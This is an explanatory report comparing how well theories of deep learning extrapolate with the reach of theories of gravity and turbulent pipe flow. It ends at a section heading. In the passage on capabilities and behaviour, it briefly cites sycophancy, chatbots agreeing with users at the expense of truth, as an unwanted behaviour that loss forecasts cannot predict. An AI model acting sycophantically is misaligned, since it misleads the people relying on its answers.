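# How far theories of deep learning can predict, compared with theories in the natural sciences

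## The question and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the branch of computing that builds neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by working through examples. Chatbots, image generators and translation programs run on such networks. A theory of deep learning is an attempt to explain how this process turns examples into a working program, and to predict how the program will turn out. Several such theories exist, but it is less clear how far any of them can predict beyond the cases its makers had already examined. The natural sciences set a demanding standard for this kind of prediction.

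General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, passed its early tests in the Solar System, where gravity is weak and planets move slowly compared with light. In January 2025 the two LIGO detectors registered gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, from two merging black holes, each more than thirty times as heavy as the Sun. A newly merged black hole rings a little like a struck bell. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2025) reports that the frequency of the black hole's main tone was within a few per cent of the theory's prediction.

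By contrast, engineers who have just trained a neural network generally have to run it to find out how it will cope with a language or a kind of photograph that they have not tried. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) contrasts gravity, which holds at the Earth's surface and also keeps the Moon in its orbit, with deep learning, which has rather few theories that carry over reliably to very different conditions. How far a theory carries over depends on the theory and on what it is used to predict.

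### How training works

A deep learning system has four ingredients, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list as architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the formula that turns an input into an output. It contains parameters, the numbers that training may change, and a large network has billions of them or more. The data are examples. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text together with the fragment of a word that comes next. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are across the examples. The learning rule changes the parameters so as to bring the loss down. Its simplest version is gradient descent:

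θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, t counts the steps, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The minus sign means that each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the step size. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training starts, like the number of layers. The parameters themselves usually start at random values.

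A network with one parameter illustrates the rule. The network multiplies its input by a number w, and the data consist of a single example, in which the input 2 should produce the output 6. With squared error as the loss, L(w) = (2w − 6)², and its slope is 8(w − 3). Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is 36 and the slope is −24, so the first step takes w to 2.4, where the loss is 1.44. The slope there is −4.8, so the second step takes w to 2.4 + 0.48 = 2.88, and the loss drops to about 0.06. A few more steps bring w very close to 3.

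In this toy case nobody needs to run the training to know how it will go. Each step multiplies the gap between w and 3 by the same factor, 1 − 8η, so after t steps

w(t) = 3 − 3(1 − 8η)^t

and the thousandth step is as easy to calculate as the second. The formula also shows where training fails. If the learning rate is above 0.25, every step overshoots by more than the one before. At 0.3, for instance, w goes from 0 to 7.2 and then to −2.88, while the loss climbs from 36 to about 71 and then 138.

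Real networks follow the same kind of rule, and their makers know it exactly because they wrote it, whereas physicists had to infer the law of gravity from observations. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since a researcher can record every parameter, slope and loss value along the way. In their account, the obstacle is complexity. The slope for one parameter depends on the values of the others, the dependence is nonlinear, and the examples (all the text on a large part of the internet, say) have no simple mathematical description. Nobody has a formula like the one for w(t) that covers such a system in full, so a researcher can know every equation and still have to compute the training step by step to find the result.

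### Theories about networks, and laws that networks find

A network generalizes if it gives correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. Given the input 1,000, the trained one-parameter network will return 3,000. This is correct if the true rule behind the data was "triple the input". But "add 4" fits the single training example just as well, and if that was the true rule, the output should have been 1,004.

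The formula for w(t) addresses a different question because it is a person's theory about the network, and it succeeds if it matches what the network does. It correctly predicts the output of 3,000 even in the world where 3,000 is wrong. A theory can therefore extrapolate well even when the network it describes extrapolates badly. It is also possible for a network to generalize well without anyone having a theory of why.

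The two are easiest to confuse when the network's subject is physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On systems outside its training data, its forecasts accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its outputs. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force varied as the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. They draw a comparison with Kepler, whose geometric patterns gave accurate orbits, and Newton, whose laws explained those patterns and applied to much else.

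*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so neighbouring positions began training with unrelated internal codes. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up, and limited the network's input to the immediate past. With these changes, the network came to represent Newtonian forces internally. When given a long history, it fitted ellipses instead.

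Both experiments concern whether networks find laws. Even if a network found one, that would not give us a theory of deep learning. An accurate forecast is also weak evidence that the network has learned a theory of anything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that such a forecast may rest on a real causal structure, a stable but unexplained correlation, or an accident of the training data. In the planetary case, a theory about networks would have had to predict, before anyone trained the transformer, that it would get the orbits right and the forces wrong, and that shortening the history it received as input would change this. From here on, this report discusses theories of this kind.

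### Extrapolation, regime and reach

A steel spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it. This is Hooke's law, and when Robert Hooke published it in the seventeenth century it was an empirical law, meaning a regularity found by fitting measurements without deriving it from anything deeper. Simon and colleagues note that many familiar laws of physics and chemistry, including Boyle's and Ohm's, also began as empirical laws and were explained later.

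Suppose the measurements cover weights from one to five kilograms. Using the law to predict the stretch at eight kilograms is extrapolation, a prediction for conditions outside the range in which anyone has tested the law. The prediction may well be correct, but a heavy enough weight shifts the metal's atoms to new places and deforms it permanently, and the stretch is then no longer proportional to the weight. The spring has entered another regime, which is a range of conditions (size, speed, scale, type of data) within which a system behaves in one characteristic way. The toy network also has regimes, with a boundary at a learning rate of 0.25. A theory's reach is how far beyond its original evidence it still predicts correctly. The reach of Hooke's law depends on where permanent stretching begins, and we can't determine that point from measurements between one and five kilograms.

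A first-principles theory derives its predictions from the basic equations of the system. Newton, for example, derived the elliptical orbits of the planets from his laws of motion and gravitation. His derivation was also a retrodiction, the derivation of a result that was already known, since Kepler had published the ellipses almost eighty years earlier. An advance prediction is stated before the result is known. Stephen Hawking argued in 1971 that the total surface area of black holes cannot shrink when they merge, but no merger was detected that could test this until 2015. *GW250114* (2025) analyzed a loud signal from January 2025 and found, with high credibility, that the final black hole's area was larger than the combined area of the original pair.

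Advance predictions carry more weight than retrodictions because a theorist who already knows the result can keep choosing assumptions, perhaps without noticing, until the theory produces it. A retrodiction can still be strong evidence if the theory left little room for such choices, as Newton's did. In deep learning, experiments are quick and explanations tend to follow them, so it is worth checking each time whether a result was predicted or retrodicted.

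### How far is far?

The natural unit for measuring how far a prediction extrapolates is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. If researchers fit a formula to networks trained with up to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and use it to predict one that will be trained with 10²⁴, they are extrapolating by four orders of magnitude. In general, the distance is the base-ten logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the most extreme value tested.

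Physicists have used the same unit to map the evidence for theories of gravity. *Linking Tests of Gravity On All Scales* (Baker, Psaltis and Skordis, 2014) measures the strength of gravity around a body by GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M the body's mass, r the distance from its centre and c the speed of light. This quantity is about 1 at the edge of a black hole and roughly 10⁻⁵ at the surface of the Sun. At the orbit of Mercury, the planet most famous for its use in testing general relativity, it is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, between seven and eight orders of magnitude smaller than for a pair of colliding black holes.

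One number is not enough, though. Baker and colleagues compare a black hole of ten solar masses with one of ten million. GM/rc² is about the same at the edge of each. The curvature of space and time there, which they plot on a second axis, falls with the square of the mass, so the two are twelve orders of magnitude apart on that axis. The two axes still leave out whether the gravitational field is steady or changing fast. Systems that look exotic can also be close to familiar conditions. *General Relativity and Cosmology* (2016) places the Hulse–Taylor pulsar, a pair of orbiting neutron stars, roughly among the Solar System tests. Which of these distances matters depends on which condition would make the theory break down, and nobody knows that for certain until it does.

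The list of conditions is longer for neural networks, and some of them can't be measured on any scale. The number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) can all be counted, so a tenfold change in any of them is well defined. A change from English to Portuguese, from one architecture to another, or from completing sentences to running an office has no obvious size. Nguyen recalls a well-known finding that image classifiers recognize cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, even though the change of background doesn't alter any of the countable quantities.

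There is no settled way to decide when a new input lies outside the training data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two ways. The first treats each photograph as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel, and draws the smallest region without dents that contains all the training photographs. The space has so many dimensions that almost any new photograph falls outside this region, so almost every prediction is an extrapolation. The second uses the fact that real photographs lie close to a thin, curved surface within that space. Measured along this surface, a new picture of a dog is usually near pictures of other dogs, so most predictions are close to interpolation. Both descriptions are probably right. Nguyen adds that there is no general and robust criterion for when an input counts as foreign to the training data.

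A claim such as "this formula extrapolates by four orders of magnitude" is therefore incomplete. It becomes testable if it specifies four orders of magnitude in compute, with the same kind of data, the same architecture and the same learning rule. Even then, it implies nothing about whether the formula would hold for a different kind of task.

### What there is to predict

Much of the existing mathematics of deep learning was never meant to predict how a particular network will behave. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sorts the field by four questions: which functions a network can represent, why training finds useful solutions, why networks with so many parameters work on new examples, and what further mechanisms are needed for modern systems such as chatbots. An answer to the first question can show that some setting of the parameters would solve a problem, but not whether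 training will find it. Zhao also insists that each result holds under its own assumptions. For example, a theorem about very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training may explain why their loss goes down without explaining how other networks learn features.

A theory that aims to forecast can have at least five kinds of target. The simplest is the final loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, on average, once training is over. A second is the course of training, which covers how the loss and the parameters change from step to step and whether the process stays stable. The formula for w(t) gives this course for the toy network. A third is the best settings, such as the learning rate at which a network of a given size will train well. These three are all numbers that a computer can log during training, and they are the main subject of learning mechanics, the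 name that Simon and colleagues propose for a physics-like theory of training.

The other two targets are harder to define. Capabilities are what a trained network can do, such as translate a contract or find the error in a proof. Behaviour is what it tends to do when it could do several things. Simon and colleagues liken the study of capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and regard it as the level farthest from their own physics of training. They liken mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology, and place it between the two.

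The loss does not determine these last two, because it is an average over a very large number of examples, and two networks can reach the same average while making different mistakes. Nguyen's example of a behaviour that developers did not want is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Even a forecast of the final loss that was correct to several decimal places would not show whether a new model would be sycophantic.

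## Gravitation: from the planets to black holes and galaxies

Newton's theory of gravity has one simple target, the pull between two bodies. His law gives the force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between their centres, and G is a constant that sets the overall strength. Dividing the force on a body by that body's own mass gives its acceleration, GM/r², where M is the mass of the other body. The mass of the falling body drops out, so a pebble and the Moon would accelerate equally at the same distance from the Earth. At twice the distance, the acceleration is a quarter as large.

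### From falling bodies to the Moon and planets

A stone near the ground is one Earth radius from the Earth's centre and accelerates at 9.8 m/s². The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away. If the same pull holds the Moon in its orbit and weakens with the square of distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 9.8/60², or 0.0027 m/s². The size and period of the orbit give the acceleration independently of this law, because a body moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². For the Moon (384,000 kilometres, 27.3 days), this also comes to 0.0027 m/s².

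In Book III of the *Principia*, first published in 1687 and later revised, Newton tested whether the force that holds the Moon in its orbit is ordinary gravity. He calculated that the Moon, if stopped and allowed to drop, would fall a little over 15 Paris feet in the first minute. The pull at the Earth's surface would be 3,600 times as strong, so a body there should fall the same distance in one second. Christiaan Huygens had already measured that fall with pendulums, and the two figures agreed to within a twelfth of an inch. Newton also argued that if the two forces were different, both would act on a stone near the Earth, and it would fall about 30 feet in the first second instead of the observed 15.

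The match is closer than Newton's data justified. He assumed a distance of 60 Earth radii, but the values he listed from other astronomers mostly ranged from 59 to 60½. The calculated fall at the surface grows with the cube of this distance, so a value of 59 would have lowered it by about 5 per cent. The test was strong evidence that the same force acts on the Moon and on falling objects, but it was accurate to a few per cent, not to a twelfth of an inch.

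The planets gave a sharper test of the exponent. In Newton's table their distances from the Sun run from 0.39 times the Earth's, for Mercury, to 9.5 times, for Saturn, and their periods fit an inverse-square force throughout. The orientation of the orbits was a more sensitive test. If the force fell off as 1/r^(2+δ), with δ small, the long axis of a nearly circular orbit would turn by about 180 × δ degrees on every revolution. With δ = 0.01, Mercury's axis would turn all the way round the Sun about twice a century, and no astronomer had seen such a motion. Newton could draw this conclusion because his mathematics covered forces that vary as r, as 1/r³ or as any other function of distance, and he used observations to choose among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* contrasts this generality with the work of Galileo and Huygens,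 who had studied only uniform gravity.

The Moon's orbit does turn, by about 3 degrees per revolution, which would correspond to an exponent of about 2.016. Newton correctly attributed this to the pull of the Sun, but it took another sixty years to show it. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut, who could derive only half of the observed turning from the Sun's pull, proposed adding a term to Newton's law. Two years later he found that the missing half came from terms he had dropped from his own approximation, so the law needed no extra term.

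Newton explained why he generalized beyond the bodies he had evidence for. In one of his rules of reasoning, he attributed to all bodies any quality that belongs to every body within reach of experiment. In another, he held that conclusions drawn from phenomena count as "accurately or very nearly true" until further phenomena correct them or reveal exceptions, but neither rule indicates where the exceptions might begin.

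### Neptune

In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, which is about twice as far from the Sun as Saturn. By the 1820s the planet was straying from the positions predicted in Alexis Bouvard's tables, and in the 1840s the discrepancy reached roughly two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravitation changed at such distances, while Bouvard suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

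Urbain Le Verrier in Paris took Newton's law of gravitation as exact and solved for the unseen planet's mass and orbit, reversing the usual problem of calculating motions from known masses. He assumed that the planet lay in roughly the same plane as the others and, to begin with, about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, following a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets. He then wrote down how its pull would shift Uranus year by year, depending on its mass and orbit. He also had to let Uranus's own orbit vary, because earlier astronomers had fitted it without allowing for another planet. He then looked for the unseen planet's position in the sky that brought the calculated path of Uranus closest to the observations.

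Johann Galle received Le Verrier's letter at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. That night he and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would come that close about once in 180 tries. John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in England, but nobody there found the planet before Galle did.

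Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position fully in advance, from a small effect on Uranus's motion. Even when the two planets are closest, Neptune pulls on Uranus with only about one six-thousandth of the Sun's force. Yet much of his solution was wrong. He put Neptune at about 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and gave it about 36 times the Earth's mass, but the true figures are 30 and 17. The two errors largely cancelled, because a heavier planet farther away can pull about as hard as a lighter one nearby. Uranus's motion gave a better estimate of Neptune's direction, because Neptune pulled Uranus forwards until Uranus overtook it around 1822, and backwards afterwards.

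The method could also succeed by accident. Percival Lowell used apparent errors in the orbits of the outer planets to argue for a further planet, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto fairly near one of Lowell's predicted positions. The discovery of Pluto's moon Charon in 1978 let astronomers calculate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to disturb Uranus noticeably. The errors disappeared once astronomers used a more accurate mass for Neptune, measured by the Voyager 2 spacecraft. So finding an object where a theory predicted it is weaker evidence for the theory if nobody has checked that the object could cause the effects it was meant to explain.

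### Vulcan and Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds

Le Verrier found what looked like the same problem in Mercury's orbit. The orbit's closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. Their combined pull accounts for about 532 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the observed motion is about 575. In 1859 Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds, and Simon Newcomb later raised it to 43.

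Le Verrier again kept Newton's law and proposed unseen mass, this time a planet or a ring of small bodies between Mercury and the Sun. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, wrote to him that he had watched a small dark object cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him that December, was convinced, and announced the discovery of the planet, named Vulcan, in January 1860. Astronomers searched for it for decades, particularly during solar eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

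Le Verrier's reasoning was sound given what was known at the time. Thirteen years earlier, he had applied the same law to the same kind of evidence with great success. Mercury was also well within the range of distances from which Newton had derived the law, so the law would have seemed less likely to fail there than at Uranus.

The obvious alternative was to change the law slightly. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall fitted the exponent to Mercury's discrepancy alone and got 2.00000016. His value is consistent with the rule of 180 × δ degrees per revolution, since δ = 0.00000016 produces about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit and Mercury makes 415 orbits in a century. But the same exponent would have to apply to the Moon, which completes more than three orbits for each one of Mercury's. By 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion were accurate enough to rule it out.

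Einstein solved the problem in November 1915 without introducing a planet or an adjustable exponent. In general relativity, mass curves space and time, and a planet follows the straightest available path through them. For one orbit around a mass M, the theory gives an extra advance of the perihelion, in radians, of

Δφ = 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For the Sun, Weisberg and Huang (2016), in *Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16*, give GM/c³ as 4.925 microseconds. Multiplied by the speed of light, this makes GM/c² about 1,477 metres. Mercury has a = 5.79 × 10¹⁰ metres and e = 0.206. The formula then gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Over 415 orbits that is 43.0 arcseconds.

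This was a retrodiction, but every quantity in the formula came from other measurements, so Einstein had nothing left to tune.

### An error that can be calculated in advance

The same theory explains why Newton's law had worked so well. If u stands for 1/r, φ for the angle around the orbit, and h for the distance from the Sun times the sideways speed (a constant for each orbit), then general relativity gives the equation

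d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c²

Without the last term, this is exactly Newton's equation, and its solution is a fixed ellipse. For a nearly circular orbit, the last term is 3v²/c² times the one before it, where v is the planet's speed. The correction therefore shrinks with the square of the speed and is almost zero for slow bodies.

With this ratio a physicist can estimate how wrong Newton's law will be before using it. For the Moon, moving at about 1 km/s, the ratio is around 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. For Mercury, at 47 km/s, it is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, but the effect adds up with each orbit, and after a century telescopes can easily detect it. For two black holes circling at half the speed of light, the ratio would be 0.75. The formula doesn't strictly apply to them, because it assumes a light body orbiting a heavy one, but a correction nearly as large as the main term shows that Newton's law is no longer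 a good approximation.

Between these extremes, physicists add further terms to Newton's law. *GWTC-4.0* (2026), one of a set of papers that test relativity against the catalogue of gravitational-wave signals, describes the corrections to a binary's motion as a series in powers of v/c. The series starts with Newton's law, and each further term extends the range of speeds that the calculation can handle. Physicists call such a theory an effective theory, which is valid within a stated range and comes with an estimate of its error near the edge of that range.

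For more than two centuries, users of Newton's law could not calculate where it would start to fail. Le Verrier could not tell from the law itself that Mercury was a different case from Uranus. That calculation only became possible in 1915, with Newton's successor theory, general relativity.

### Pulsars and colliding black holes

Physicists then had to extrapolate from general relativity too. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016) explain in *Tests of general relativity with GW150914* that two orbiting bodies in Newtonian gravity keep a constant orbital period. General relativity predicts that they lose energy by emitting gravitational waves, so they draw closer together and the period shortens.

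The first system that could test this was the Hulse–Taylor pulsar, which Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor found in 1974. The system has two neutron stars, each with about 1.4 times the Sun's mass, that orbit each other every 7.75 hours. One of them is a pulsar, whose radio pulses arrive so regularly that it serves as a clock. The orbit's periastron, the equivalent of a planet's perihelion, moves 4.2 degrees a year, about 35,000 times Mercury's rate according to *Timing Measurements of the Relativistic Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16* (2010).

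Nobody has measured the two stars' masses independently, so that advance alone is a weak test of the theory. Weisberg and Huang used it, with one other relativistic effect, to work out the masses. Given those masses, general relativity predicts a single rate at which the orbit should shrink, whereas Newton's theory predicts no shrinkage. Weisberg and Huang analysed 9,257 pulse arrival times from 1981 to 2012 and found that the orbital period shortens by about 76 microseconds a year. After correcting for the system's acceleration within the Galaxy, they put the ratio of observed to predicted decay at 0.9983 ± 0.0016.

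A later discovery, the double pulsar, allows a better test. Its two neutron stars orbit each other every 2.45 hours, and both have been visible as pulsars. In *Strong-field Gravity Tests with the Double Pulsar*, Kramer, Stairs and colleagues (2021) used 16 years of observations to measure seven relativistic effects. Two of these are enough to determine the masses, so the other five are independent checks. The most precise check is of the energy lost to gravitational waves, which agrees with general relativity to 0.013 per cent. The timing was so precise that the leading terms of the theory were not enough, and they had to include higher-order ones. A theory with the wrong structure could have fitted the leading effects and still easily have failed when the higher-order terms were tested.

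The stars of the double pulsar move at only about 0.002 times the speed of light and will take some 85 million years to merge. On 14 September 2015 the LIGO detectors made the first direct detection of gravitational waves, a signal named GW150914, from two black holes that reached about half the speed of light before they merged. The orbital period of binary pulsars shortens by at most about a trillionth of a second per second. In the last moments of GW150914, the black holes' orbital period shortened by between 0.1 and 1 second per second, at least eleven orders of magnitude faster.

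Physicists had already calculated the waveform for such a merger by solving Einstein's equations on computers. Abbott and colleagues subtracted the best-fitting waveform from the data and found only ordinary detector noise left. From this they inferred a match of at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They also tested the terms of the v/c series one at a time, varying each coefficient from its predicted value to see whether the fit improved. This evidence was much weaker, because for some terms they could not have detected an error as large as the coefficient itself.

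The signal of January 2025 tightened these limits. It was about as strong at the Earth as the one from 2015, but it stood out from the noise three times as clearly because the detectors had improved. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* reports that the leading coefficient of the series agrees with the theory to within 3 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for dozens of earlier signals combined. The paper also reports that the final black hole rang with a second, faster-fading tone, whose frequency is within about 30 per cent of the predicted value.

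The tests become less precise as the conditions become more extreme, from about one part in eight thousand for the double pulsar to a few per cent, at best, for merging black holes. A small deviation that occurs only in the strongest fields could therefore have gone undetected. Even so, general relativity has needed no adjustment to describe systems ranging from Mercury's orbit to black holes moving at half the speed of light.

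### Galaxies

Newton's law fails badly in the outskirts of galaxies when it is applied only to the matter that astronomers can see. General relativity does no better, because gravity there is extremely weak and the stars move slowly compared with light, so the two theories agree almost exactly.

A star on a circular orbit moves at a speed given by v² = GM/r, where r is the orbit's radius and M is the mass inside it (for a roughly spherical galaxy). The planets follow this rule closely. Nearly all the Solar System's mass is in the Sun, so their speeds fall with distance, from 47 km/s for Mercury to 5.4 km/s for Neptune. Most of a galaxy's visible stars also lie towards the middle, so orbital speeds should fall farther out. In the 1970s Vera Rubin and Kent Ford, using visible light, and other astronomers, using radio waves from hydrogen gas, found that the speeds mostly stay nearly constant,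 giving a nearly flat rotation curve (a plot of speed against distance from the centre).

In a galaxy where stars 33,000 light years from the centre move at 200 km/s, the formula gives about 93 billion solar masses inside that orbit. If the galaxy had no other mass, the speed at three times the distance would be 115 km/s. If the observed speed there is still 200 km/s, the formula requires three times the mass inside the larger orbit, about 280 billion solar masses. The telescope shows little extra light, so either most of the mass is invisible or the law is wrong.

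The dark matter hypothesis adds a large halo of unseen mass around each galaxy. Much of the evidence for it comes from observations other than galaxy rotation. In 1933 Fritz Zwicky noticed that galaxies in clusters move too fast for the clusters' visible mass. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other. Their hot gas, which makes up most of the ordinary matter, collided and lagged behind the galaxies. But the bending of light from more distant galaxies shows that most of the total mass is still with the clusters' galaxies. The faint radiation left over from the early universe dates from long before galaxies formed, and its pattern of slightly hotter and cooler spots fits a universe with about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter.

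The other possibility is that the law changes. Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983 that it does so below a certain acceleration, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². His proposal goes by the name of MOND, for modified Newtonian dynamics. Far below a₀, the true acceleration is the square root of a₀ times the Newtonian one. For a circular orbit this gives

v²/r = √(a₀GM/r²), and so v⁴ = GMa₀

The distance cancels out, so the rotation curve is flat and the orbital speed depends only on the ordinary mass. In the galaxy above, the stars at 33,000 light years accelerate at 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², which is about where the change should begin. Saturn's acceleration towards the Sun is more than 100,000 times greater, so if Milgrom is right, observations of the Solar System never tested gravity at the low accelerations where the change occurs.

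MOND has made some good advance predictions. Milgrom expected that faint, spread-out galaxies, where accelerations are low everywhere, would show a large discrepancy even near their centres, and later observations confirmed this. In 2016 Stacy McGaugh, Federico Lelli and James Schombert compared 2,693 points in 153 galaxies and found that they could predict the actual acceleration from the visible matter alone, with very little scatter. Dark matter models can reproduce such a relation, but only through the details of how galaxies form inside their halos, while MOND implied it from the start with one constant. In 2024 Tobias Mistele, McGaugh and others used the bending of light to trace the flat rotation curves out to around a million light years, and possibly beyond, without finding the edge of a halo.

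MOND does much worse outside galaxies. Even with the modified law, galaxy clusters need roughly twice their visible mass. MOND also needs a relativistic version to predict how light bends or how the early universe behaved, and the best known of these, Jacob Bekenstein's TeVeS, has failed. Kramer and colleagues found it practically incompatible with observations of the double pulsar, and they note that it had already failed once astronomers confirmed that gravitational waves travel at the speed of light. Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a replacement in 2021 that can match the cosmic microwave background, but it does so with extra fields that behave much like dark matter in the early universe.

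Recent tests closer to Earth have not settled the question. Pairs of stars that orbit each other at thousands of times the Earth–Sun distance seem ideal for such a test, because their accelerations are below a₀ and they should contain almost no dark matter. Kyu-Hyun Chae reported in 2023 that these pairs move faster than Newton's law allows, by about the amount that MOND requires. Indranil Banik and colleagues, using data from the same satellite, concluded in 2024 that Newton's law fits far better. Part of the disagreement is over how many of the pairs have an undetected third star, whose mass could also explain the extra speed. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, which uses seven tonnes of liquid xenon deep underground in South Dakota, reported in 2024 that it had found no sign of dark matter particles in 280 days of data.

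The evidence leans towards dark matter being another Neptune rather than another Vulcan. Vulcan was proposed to explain one discrepancy and had no other evidence for it, whereas clusters, bent light and the early universe all point to unseen mass, in broadly consistent amounts. But Galle saw Neptune by the light it reflected, while everything known about dark matter is inferred from its gravity, using the law in question. Dark matter theorists also have not agreed on an explanation for the regularity that McGaugh and colleagues found, which could turn out to be a sign that the law is wrong, as Mercury's 43 arcseconds were.

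Galaxies can't count as either a success or a failure of Newton's law until someone detects dark matter particles or finds a modified law that also works for galaxy clusters and the early universe. Calculating motions from the law requires knowing the masses, and nobody has independently measured all the mass in a galaxy.

### How far each test went

The table's distances start from the planets as far out as Saturn for Newton's law, and from Mercury's orbital speed, about 0.00016 times the speed of light, for general relativity.

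| System | Conditions tested | Distance from the original evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 30 times the Earth–Sun distance | 0.5 orders of magnitude in distance | Newton's law: planet within 1° of the predicted place |
| Mercury's perihelion | Known distance, much finer measurement | None in distance | Newton's law: 43 arcseconds per century short. General relativity: correct |
| Hulse–Taylor pulsar | About 0.001 of light speed | 0.8 orders of magnitude in speed | General relativity: agrees to about 0.2% |
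| Double pulsar | About 0.002 of light speed | 1.1 orders of magnitude in speed | General relativity: agrees to 0.013% |
| GW150914 and GW250114 | Up to about half of light speed | 3.5 orders of magnitude in speed | General relativity: no deviation found; best limits a few per cent |
| Outskirts of galaxies | Accelerations near 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² | 5 to 6 orders of magnitude in acceleration | Newton's law: fails unless most of the mass is unseen |

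## Flow in pipes: known equations and a power law that broke

Flow in pipes resembles deep learning more than planetary motion does. Physicists have had the equations for about two hundred years, but for most pipes in practical use nobody can turn them into a formula for the flow. The obstacle is complexity, as it is with the neural networks that Simon and colleagues describe.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of a fluid:

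∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure and ρ the density. The kinematic viscosity ν measures how strongly neighbouring layers of fluid drag on each other, relative to the density. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, and the right side is the push from pressure differences plus the drag from the surrounding fluid. For liquids, and for gases moving well below the speed of sound, a further equation sets the flow into any small region equal to the flow out.

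When fluid flows slowly through a round pipe, it moves in smooth layers and the equations have an exact solution. In faster flow, the layers break up into eddies of many sizes, which is called turbulence. The term (u·∇)u in the equations, which multiplies the velocity by its own gradient, lets energy pass from large eddies to small ones and makes tiny disturbances grow. *Turbulence generation supported by an inverse energy transfer through a zig-zag pattern* (2026) calls turbulence one of the unsolved mysteries of classical physics, and *Analytical Solutions for Simple Turbulent Shear Flows* describes all existing formulas for turbulent pipe flow as empirical or semi-empirical.

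A computer can simulate the eddies step by step, but the computation required rises steeply with the speed and size of the flow, so engineers still depend on experiments.

### The Reynolds number and scale models

Osborne Reynolds, who studied the onset of turbulence in glass tubes in the 1880s, gave his name to the number that makes those experiments useful:

Re = UD/ν

For a pipe, U is the average speed and D is the diameter. The Reynolds number compares the fluid's tendency to keep moving with the viscous drag that smooths out its motion. Pipe flow is normally smooth at Reynolds numbers below about 2,000 and turbulent above several thousand. Water moving at 1 metre per second through a pipe 10 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 100,000.

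Suppose that lengths are measured in pipe diameters, speeds in multiples of U, and time and pressure in matching units. The Navier–Stokes equations then become

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u

and the fluid's density, its viscosity and the size of the pipe appear only through Re. Two smooth pipes with the same Reynolds number therefore have the same flow, apart from a change of scale. Air has about fifteen times the kinematic viscosity of water, so air moving at 1 metre per second through a duct 1.5 metres wide matches the water pipe.

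This is why a small model can stand in for a large pipe or an aircraft, provided that every ratio affecting the flow matches. A one-tenth-scale model of an airliner in ordinary air would need ten times the airliner's speed to reach the same Reynolds number. It would then be supersonic and produce shock waves that the real aircraft does not. Some wind tunnels solve this by compressing or chilling the gas, which lowers its kinematic viscosity.

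The Reynolds number also changes what counts as extrapolation. The flow in a pipe ten times wider than any tested may have a Reynolds number well inside the tested range, in which case no extrapolation is needed. Simon and colleagues compare this kind of rescaling with the study of hyperparameters in neural networks. A prediction for a higher Reynolds number than anyone has measured is still an extrapolation, and the history of pipe friction shows how such predictions can fail.

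### Two formulas for friction

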